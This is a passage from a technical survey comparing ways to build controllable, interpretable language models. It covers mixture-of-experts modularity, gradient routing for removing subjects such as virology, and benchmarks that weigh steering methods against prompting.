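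Splitting a model into experts seems to make its neurons easier to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), a single neuron inside an expert was often nearly as good at detecting a concept as a group of neurons, whereas single neurons in dense models did much worse. Across twelve models, individual neurons matched single concepts more closely when the model used fewer experts at once. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) also aimed for interpretable neurons in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, using wide experts in which few neurons are active.

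Experts can contain readable neurons and still not be modular. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) took a standard model with 128 experts per layer and kept only the 25% most relevant to a subject, such as physics. Accuracy on that subject fell by about 10 points. One reason is that experts in standard models often specialise in prepositions, punctuation and the like, which appear in text on every subject.

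EMO changes how the router chooses during training. It averages the router's scores over a whole document, picks the experts with the highest averages as that document's pool, and makes every token choose from the pool. Suppose there are four experts, each token uses one, and the pool for a recipe has two:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Standard choice | EMO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
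| olive | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| and | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |
| feta | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.20 | | |

The pool is experts 1 and 3. In a standard model, expert 4 might handle "and" in every text. Under EMO, the experts for recipes must learn to handle "and" themselves, so they can work without expert 4. The pool's size varies randomly between documents, which prepares the model to run with different numbers of experts.

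The largest EMO model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. Keeping only 25% of its experts lowered its accuracy on the chosen subject by about 1 point, and keeping only 12.5% lowered it by about 3 points. The same reductions lowered the standard model's accuracy by about 10 and 15 points. With all experts in place, EMO matched the standard model on general knowledge (42.8% against 42.4%) and scored up to 2 points lower on several other tests. These results show that the selected experts are sufficient for a subject, but not that the full model would lose the subject without them.

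*FlexOlmo* (2025) divides a model into modules by dataset. Each data owner trains a module, called an expert, on private data, and the model combines these experts with one trained on public text. Users can leave out any owner's expert without further training. Adding the owners' experts improved results by an average of 41% over the public expert alone. Wang and colleagues object that dividing a model by fixed domains requires labels, restricts what the model learns, and makes it harder to apply to new subjects.

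### What happens when experts are switched off

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) used far more experts in *Monet*, 262,144 per layer, hoping that each would have a single meaning. Some do look very specific. One responds to "Bay" in place names, and another to the same letters in "Bayesian".

Storing so many complete networks would take too much memory, so Monet builds each expert from two halves. A layer stores 512 halves of each type, and each of the 512 × 512 possible pairs counts as one expert. Every half therefore belongs to 512 experts. Removing an expert prevents that pair from running but doesn't erase its weights, because other experts still use both halves.

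To test removal, Park and colleagues assigned an expert to one of 14 academic subjects if the router used it at least twice as much for that subject as for any other. About 2.2% of experts qualified for each subject. They blocked one subject's experts at a time and tested the model on all 14, then did something similar with three other models. The table averages their results:

| Model | What they removed | Loss on the target subject | Loss on the other subjects |
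|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | experts specific to the subject | 2.7 points | 0.2 points |
| OLMoE, a standard mixture of experts | the expert most active for the subject | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Llama 1.3B, a dense model | neurons specific to the subject | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder | autoencoder features for the subject | 4.2 points | 4.0 points |

Monet had by far the best ratio of intended to unintended loss. But before any removal it scored only about 35% on this benchmark, and guessing gives 25%, so its score had little room to fall. In the Gemma row, every subject lost about the same amount whichever features the researchers suppressed, so the losses mostly reflect the damage from inserting an autoencoder.

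A version of Monet trained on code gives stronger evidence. Its score was the share of programming problems it solved in at least one of 100 attempts. Removing the Python experts lowered the Python score by 30.6 percentage points and the scores for five other languages by an average of 1.1 points. The separation was weaker for JavaScript, where removing the experts lowered the JavaScript score by 9.1 points and the other scores by an average of 1.4. Averages can also hide overlap between two languages, since removing the Java experts lowered the Python score by 5.3 points.

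Toxic language was spread more widely across experts. Removing the 4.1% of experts whose activity correlated most with toxicity lowered the probability of toxic output on toxic prompts from 93% to 77%, without reducing average benchmark accuracy. Removing 14.4% lowered it to 56%, but accuracy fell from 47.8% to 46.7%. All of these tests switch experts off, so their good results are little evidence that forcing an expert on where the router would not have chosen it would work.

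Studies disagree about how much experts specialise in ordinary mixture-of-experts models. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites one study's claim that knowledge is spread more widely in these models than in dense ones, and several others finding that experts specialise by function or meaning. It also cites work in which deactivating individual experts reliably steered behaviour. Wide spread of knowledge and reliable steering could both occur, because a behaviour may depend on one expert even if facts are spread across many.

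### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Gradient routing lets the designer decide where knowledge goes. During training, a model computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how a small change to that weight would affect the loss, and uses it to update the weight. Cloud and colleagues multiply some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In their code, a masked layer passes on

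m × a + (1 − m) × copy of a

where a is the layer's activation, m is the mask, and the copy has the same value as a but blocks gradients. With m = 1, the weights that produce a learn as usual. With m = 0, they learn nothing through this path. The sum equals a in both cases, so the mask affects what the model learns from a text but not what it predicts at that step.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter model and chose the first number of its hidden state to represent California. Whenever the next token was "California", layers 6 to 18 could learn only through that number. After training, the output rows most aligned with it belonged to "California" and its variants, followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". Adding a constant to this number made the model write about California. Labelling one word therefore gave the researchers a built-in control point without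 a concept bottleneck, but the control also covers other states, which they had not intended.

In a smaller experiment, Cloud and colleagues tested whether the masks kept information about a digit out of the part of the encoding not assigned to it. A network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, and the masks assigned the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a new network to rebuild every digit from the second half alone. It rebuilt 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for all images of 0 to 4. This test is stricter than checking that two vectors are perpendicular, because the new network could also have used nonlinear traces of 0 to 4.

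Removing knowledge from a language model was less selective. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, the team routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The team repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then tried to restore the virology knowledge with two examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on web text. The virology knowledge was partly separate, but the rest of the model had come to depend on the deleted neurons for other things.

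### Preparing the model for removal

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project of Anthropic and its fellows programme, reduced this dependence by training the model with the reserved part switched off some of the time. They also masked the updates to the weights themselves instead of blocking gradients at activations, which disturbed the rest of training less. Three rules govern training:

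| Text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | all | only the reserved part |
| Labelled as something else | all except the reserved part | everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removes the subject from the model. This edit is not off-distribution because the model already ran without those weights during training, much as the steering phases prepared Steerling-8B for added vectors.

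The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. With these parts removed, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. It kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than a model trained without articles on those subjects or biology. The penalty was equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. The model took 350 steps of retraining to regain the lost biology, the same as the model that had never seen biology or the related subjects. When a standard method was used to remove the knowledge from a finished model, retraining restored it in only 50 steps.

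### Why incomplete labels matter less than expected

Instead of separating a kind of text, designers can filter it out of the training data, but this fails when labels are missing because the model learns from every example the filter misses. Gradient routing can still work in that case because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved part has learned to predict labelled Spanish text, it also helps to predict unlabelled Spanish text, so the other weights have fewer errors to correct and learn less Spanish.

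This happens only if the reserved part is active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with one that gives each domain its own expert and runs only the expert that matches the label. With incomplete labels, the general expert had to predict the unlabelled examples alone, so it learned the subject, and removing the other expert did not remove that knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two token counts, 0.007, leakage, which here means knowledge that ends up in the wrong weights, not extra information in a concept value. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and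 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, whereas for filtering it is always 1. It also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny.

### Several modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the method to several subjects at once. Every MLP layer has a large core that is always active and one small module per subject:

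layer output = core + m₁ × module 1 + m₂ × module 2 + …

Each m is 0 or 1. On a text about subject 1, the core and module 1 both contribute to the prediction. Training always updates module 1 on such a text, but updates the core only some of the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works with or without it.

The team judged a removal by how early in training an ordinary model had reached the same loss. A compute ratio of 0.6 means the ordinary model reached that loss after 60% of its training. In a model trained on stories, the ratio was 0.99 for a topic whose module was on and 0.61 for a topic whose module was off. Separate models trained without the unwanted topics scored 0.99 on topics they were trained on and 0.65 on the unwanted ones. On general performance, the model with modules scored 0.94 and the separate models scored 0.96.

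An 800-million-parameter model had four modules for specialised technical subjects. When only half of the training data was labelled, its average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Roland and colleagues deleted the labels at random, but real labelling errors may concentrate on unusual or ambiguous texts, which they list as an open question.

The modules also passed two tests that steering vectors often fail. Performance on one subject stayed the same when all four modules were on, although training had never used them together, so one training run provides 16 usable combinations. Gradually raising a module's multiplier from 0 to 1 restored performance on its subject to the normal level without changing general performance, so the multiplier can be used to adjust the model's ability in that subject.

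The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with a single run at each of the two largest sizes. The results measure how well the model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks. Nobody yet knows whether the separation persists after instruction tuning, and Anthropic has not used the method in its production models.

### Boundaries, separation and shared knowledge

| | Backpack models | Mixtures of experts | Gradient routing |
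|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the boundaries | training, within the limits of single words | usually the router, sometimes guided by documents; in some designs, the designer or data owners | the designer, through labels |
| What people must find afterwards | what each sense means | which experts serve a subject | what else the module has absorbed |
| What the modules share | the transformer that sets the weights | attention layers and often an expert that is always on; in Monet, also the halves of experts | attention layers and the core |

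Gradient routing has the best evidence of separation, because researchers have measured its effects on the target ability and the rest of the model, and have tested attempts to restore that ability and combinations of modules. Like designs that give each subject its own expert, it lets a designer choose which subject to isolate before training, but it works better with incomplete labels. However, every new subject needs labels and a new training run, whereas a user of EMO can select experts for a new subject from a single worked example.

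None of these designs isolates all of a model's knowledge of a subject. A compute ratio of 0.61 is far from 0, and the models trained without the topic did no better, because grammar and general knowledge already predict much of any text. Some of that general knowledge also bears directly on the subject. A model without its module for Mediterranean cooking could still describe olives, explain how to roast vegetables, list the countries that border the Mediterranean and put together a plausible recipe. Removing that knowledge would damage the model's answers about farming, ordinary cooking and geography. Roland and colleagues conclude that when a target ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, clean separation may be impossible with any method.

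## How built-in control compares with prompting and found directions

To show that built-in control points are more reliable, researchers have to compare several methods on the same task. The largest such comparisons test prompting, fine-tuning and found directions in ordinary models. The closest equivalent for built-in designs uses models with only a few million parameters.

### AxBench and the lead of prompting

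Wu and colleagues built AxBench because researchers had been testing steering methods separately. Its 500 concepts come from a public list of labelled sparse autoencoder features for the Gemma 2 models. A language model writes examples of each concept by answering the same instruction twice, once with the concept and once without it. Each method learns from these examples and then steers the model being tested while it answers ordinary instructions, most of them unrelated to the concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a prompt instructing the model being tested to include the concept in its replies.

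Prompting did best, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders did worse than much simpler methods, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own labels. To check the judge model, five people each graded 30 replies. Their scores correlated about as well with the judge's (0.58) as with each other's (0.57). Averaging over thousands of replies removes random disagreement, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects all of the judge's scores.

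Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, point out that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The models had no such training for added vectors. Prompting's lead therefore fits the idea behind the steering phases in Steerling-8B's training, that a model responds best to the kind of control it was trained on.

They also argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because its feature labels were poor. They relabelled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts. For example, a feature got the label "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and few elsewhere. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, where AxBench had used one strength for all. With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to AxBench's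 score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights, but still did worse than prompting.

However, the method discards features that seem to have little effect on the output and keeps the 50 best feature-tag matches. The result shows that sparse autoencoders contain some good controls, but a user who needs a particular concept may not find it among them. A list of built-in concepts also has gaps, but its designers can choose what to include.

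### Methods that overtook prompting on the same score

Some newer methods score higher than prompting, including *MetaSteer*, which changes attention weights. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods under the same conditions. The table shows some of their results for Gemma-2-9B, as changes from the unsteered model. The first three columns of numbers use a scale of 0 to 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of all three. The last column averages over the four other languages they tested.

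| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Overall, English | Overall, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +1.18 | +1.13 |
| Prompt written for the concept | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +1.03 | +0.98 |
| Fixed prompt with the concept's name | +1.45 | −0.51 | +0.03 | +0.98 | +0.85 |
| LoReFT (learned edits at several layers) | +1.23 | −0.39 | −0.13 | +0.92 | +0.73 |
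| HyperSteer (a network writes the vector) | +1.25 | −0.44 | −0.09 | +0.91 | +0.70 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | +0.82 | −0.19 | −0.11 | +0.69 | +0.65 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction) | +1.24 | −0.91 | −0.22 | +0.58 | +0.35 |
| Difference of means | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.09 |

A-PSR also scored higher than the written prompt on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, 0.95 to 0.84. It learns a direction for every layer, adjusts the strength for each token, and is designed to mimic the effect of a prompt. Like A-PSR, the adapter in *DIAL* improved steering by copying prompting, in its case by learning from the model's own prompted predictions.

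A-PSR's advantage depends on having enough labelled examples. It had 144 per concept in the main test. In a separate test with 24 per concept, its overall gain on the larger model was 0.91, compared with 1.06 for the written prompt. HyperSteer and difference of means lost a smaller share of their effect than A-PSR did when examples were scarce. HyperSteer trains one network on all the concepts together, which may explain why it needs few examples of each.

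The choice of layer could also affect the ranking. Every method that edits a single layer used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but 48% of the way through the larger one. The single-layer version of A-PSR gained 0.32 on the smaller model and 0.93 on the larger one. This gap between the models was much bigger than for the version that edits every layer. Some of the weaker methods might have done better at another layer.

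### Damage outside the steered reply

A reply about baseball can be relevant and fluent even if the same edit has made the model worse at mathematics. Yang and colleagues therefore measured eleven kinds of damage:

- **Language:** relevance to the instruction and fluency.
- **Abilities:** language understanding, general knowledge, mathematics, and following exact instructions such as a word limit.
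- **Safety and reliability:** truthfulness, two measures of social bias, the success rate of jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless requests.

They express each change as a share of the measure's full range, so that they can average all eleven:

damage = (score without steering − score with steering) / range

The sign is reversed for measures where a lower score is better. Suppose steering lowers fluency from 1.8 to 1.4 on the scale of 0 to 2, lowers mathematics accuracy from 60% to 50%, and raises truthfulness from 70% to 72%. The three damages are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.02, which average 0.09.

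At the strength with the best overall score, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average damage of 0.11 and 0.12. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt while doing less damage. A-PSR can still be the better choice for users who will accept the damage, because it can put more of a concept into the text than the prompt does.

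Averaging the eleven measures equally is debatable, since a user may care far more about jailbreaks than about word limits. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, still no method beat the prompt on both concept expression and damage. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figure dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. The methods also ranked differently on different measures. In particular, a method's effect on refusals of harmless requests was a poor predictor of its other side effects.

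Methods that learn the edit by training generally balanced effect and damage better than methods that compute it from hidden states, such as difference of means. This is further evidence that training matters, though here the training improved the edit, not the model being edited. None of the 23 methods used a model with built-in concepts. Steerling-8B's final steering score was close to an earlier checkpoint's score for prompting, but Guide Labs measured only the steered text, so it is unknown whether steering the model causes any of the eleven kinds of damage.

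### Three premises for an interpretable model

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) directly compared several built-in designs in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They derived the designs from three premises about what a person needs in order to understand and control a model.

The model must represent each concept as the user understands it. Only the order of the values matters, so if the user thinks one recipe is more Mediterranean than another, the model must give it a higher value. Suppose a user rates three recipes 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. A model that gives 2, 3 and 7 has the right order, even though its values are far from the ratings. Values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 are closer on average but reverse the last two recipes. In a small artificial test, the network trained to match the ratings had the lowest average error but got the order wrong most often.

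The concepts must also determine the output, so two inputs with the same concept values must produce the same result. Barbiero and colleagues test this with a score that compares the input directions that change the output with those that change the concepts. The score is 0 if the output's directions are all combinations of the concepts' directions, and 1 if they are all perpendicular to them. With one concept and one output, it is 1 minus the squared cosine similarity between the two directions. For example, if the concept changes along (1, 0) and the output along (0.8, 0.6), the score is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

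Finally, the user must be able to work out how the concepts combine, which is possible with a weighted sum but not with a rule that has a thousand conditions.

These definitions do not exclude leakage. In the earlier news example, the model predicted a pronoun from small differences in the "sports" value between articles about men's and women's matches. If the user considers both kinds of article equally about sport, the premise about meaning allows either kind to have the higher value. The output depends only on the concept value, through a simple formula. The model therefore meets all three premises, yet correcting the value to 1 changes the predicted gender.

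Barbiero and colleagues also applied the second test to Steerling-8B. With its 500 most active named concepts, the score fell below 0.1, which they take to mean that predictions depend almost entirely on about 1.5% of the named concepts. For comparison, a Qwen2.5 model's written reasoning scored above 0.8 when they tested whether it determined the model's answers.

The Steerling-8B result is weaker evidence than it appears, because adding concepts can lower the score even if the model does not use them. In the two-dimensional example, adding a second concept that responds along (0, 1) would lower the score to 0, because the two concepts together cover every direction, including the direction of an output that depends on neither. Five hundred concepts can cover a large part of a model's hidden-state space in the same way. The analysis also left out the unknown concepts, which contribute to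 the logits as well.

### A penalty in training or a rule in the architecture

Designers can enforce a premise by adding a penalty to the training loss or by choosing an architecture that cannot violate it. A penalty works with any network, but it only encourages the premise to hold on the training data. An architecture whose output layer receives only concept values guarantees the second premise for every input, including those outside the training distribution.

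Barbiero and colleagues illustrated the difference with a small network that took two numbers as input. A penalty applied at one point made the output depend on the concept only near that point, while the architectural version worked everywhere. The example understates how well penalties usually work, because designers normally apply them across the whole training set. But the rise in Steerling-8B's independence loss suggests that large models may have a similar problem.

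The architecture cannot easily guarantee the first premise. All the concept-based language models in the study learn the meanings of their concepts through a loss, so those meanings depend on the labels.

Concept labels supplied by other models may rank examples in the wrong order. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image, each redder than the last, and tested three models that can supply such labels. All three often got the order wrong, and two could change their answer when the images were swapped. Comparing each image with a set of examples already sorted by redness completely corrected one model's order without retraining. This approach could help with concepts such as formality, if people can agree on the order of the examples.

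### A residual that cannot interfere with the concepts

Barbiero and colleagues set two conditions for the residual channel of a concept-based model. Isolation means that the residual does not affect how the concept part of the model learns. The concept part trains on its own prediction error, and the residual learns to correct the remaining error without sending gradients back to the concept part. Consistency means that editing a concept changes the full model's logits by the same amount as it changes the logits of the concept part alone.

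In the earlier example, "olive" stayed likely after a user switched off Mediterranean cooking because the residual channel supplied 1 of the 4 points in the word's logit. Isolation would help because a concept part trained alone would learn to supply all 4 points, leaving nothing for the residual to add. Setting the named value to 0 would then lower the logit to 0, the same as in any other text.

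This works only if the concept value is accurate. If the value misses some Mediterranean recipes, the residual will learn to compensate for them, and the isolation condition doesn't stop the residual from using information about the concept.

### Four built-in designs in small language models

Barbiero and colleagues trained an ordinary language model and four models with named concepts on simple children's stories. Each model had four layers and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The concept-based models also had 623 concepts, which the researchers extracted with a process modelled on Atlas. The "Steerling-style" model is a small one they built to imitate the design of Steerling-8B.

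| Model | Parameters | Residual | Where they edited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.2 million | not applicable | not edited |
| Plain bottleneck | 4.9 million | none | concept values |
| Free residual | 9.8 million | no constraints | concept values |
| Isolated residual | 6.0 million | isolated by the architecture, with consistency encouraged by the loss | concept values |
| Steerling-style | 6.1 million | isolation and consistency encouraged by the loss | hidden states in early layers |

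The plain bottleneck predicted new text far worse than the ordinary model, with a perplexity more than ten times as high. Adding a residual closed most of this gap. The model with the isolated residual did best of the four, but when the researchers switched its residual off, its perplexity rose to about that of the plain bottleneck. All four models detected their concepts accurately.

The researchers then measured how much editing a concept changed the next-token probabilities on average. With the free residual, the effect was about a third of that in the plain bottleneck. With the isolated residual, it was about twice as large as with the free one, and it was the same whether the residual was on or off. This is the study's most useful result for steering because it shows that a model can gain accuracy from a residual without the residual reducing the edit's effect.

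The isolated model's effect was still about a third smaller than the plain bottleneck's. Isolation should leave the concept part the same as one trained alone, so either the two concept parts differed in some other way or the isolation was incomplete.

A second test measured the total probability of words associated with a group of concepts. In the plain bottleneck and the isolated model, this probability more than doubled when the group's values went from 0 to 1. It rose less in the model with the free residual. It changed most in the Steerling-style model, rising from almost zero when the researchers suppressed the group to about the plain bottleneck's level when they added it.

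The Steerling-style model had the weakest average effect in the first test and the sharpest control in the second. The first test counts any change in the predictions, while the second counts only changes to the intended words, so this model's edits may have been more selective. But these results don't establish whether the design was responsible, because the researchers edited this model by adding vectors in early layers, where the rest of the network could respond to them, and edited the others at the concept values, just before the output. Changing the concept values in all four models would have been a fairer comparison. Neither test measured the quality of longer steered texts.

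### Whether the trade-off is an artefact of design

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They write in their abstract that the interpretable language models match ordinary ones, but in the experiments these models closed most but not all of the gap in perplexity. They also had more parameters than the ordinary model, 43% more in the isolated design.

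The paper's theory implies a trade-off when the output depends only on concepts. Concept values computed from an input can't contain more information about the next word than the input does, and usually contain less. The residual restores the missing information, but the named concepts then no longer determine the output. The isolated model predicts well with the residual on, but partly violates the second premise. Turning the residual off satisfies the premise but makes the model predict badly. It is useful that the isolated design lets a user choose between these settings, but relying on the concepts alone still makes predictions worse.

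The experiments support the narrower claim that a model can gain accuracy from a residual while its concepts keep most of their effect. The isolated model was about 1,300 times smaller than Steerling-8B, and it is unknown whether the result holds in larger models. The experiments used children's stories with only 2,000 different tokens, which require little of the knowledge, reasoning or specialised language that a general-purpose model needs. They also measured prediction only through perplexity.

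### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares steering for the same concepts in open-ended text between two language models that differ only in whether they have built-in control points. AxBench and the damage suite compare many methods, but only on ordinary models. Barbiero and colleagues trained a similar ordinary model but never steered it with found directions.

Some studies come close to a direct comparison. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues reduced gender bias much more by editing a Backpack model than by editing a comparable transformer, but they tested only that bias. Geiger and colleagues compared the same network with and without training on swapped hidden states. The training greatly improved control, but the tasks each had a single correct answer. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without a concept layer at several compute budgets. They compared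 the models' losses but not their response to steering, so those pairs would be a natural place to start.

A fair test would control for labels. Steerling-8B learned from concept labels on more than a trillion tokens, while AxBench methods typically learn from around a hundred examples per concept. If the model with built-in control points performed better, the extra labels could be the reason. Researchers could rule this out by using the same labelled texts to estimate directions in the ordinary model. They should also estimate directions in the concept-based model, to see whether its training makes found directions work better too, and prompt both models for the same concepts.

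The test should compare methods at equal text quality, because the ranking can change with strength. Suppose built-in control gives these concept scores at three levels of quality, and a found direction gives the others:

| Text quality (0 to 2) | Concept score, built-in control | Concept score, found direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Built-in control is better for users who need good text, and the found direction is better for those who want as much of the concept as possible. A comparison at a single steering strength could favor either method, depending on the strength chosen.

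Some prompts should conflict with the concept, such as a request for a formal letter while the user steers towards casual language. The researchers should choose the steering strength on one set of prompts, test it on another, and report how often steering has no effect or the wrong effect. They should also steer for two or more concepts at once, including combinations that were rare in training, because separate controls should have the greatest advantage there over found directions that overlap.

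A test limited to built-in concepts would favour built-in control, because it would leave out new concepts, which the other methods can handle with little preparation. A prompt needs only a description of the concept, and a found direction needs only some examples. Including concepts outside the built-in list would show how much a user loses when the designers did not anticipate a request.
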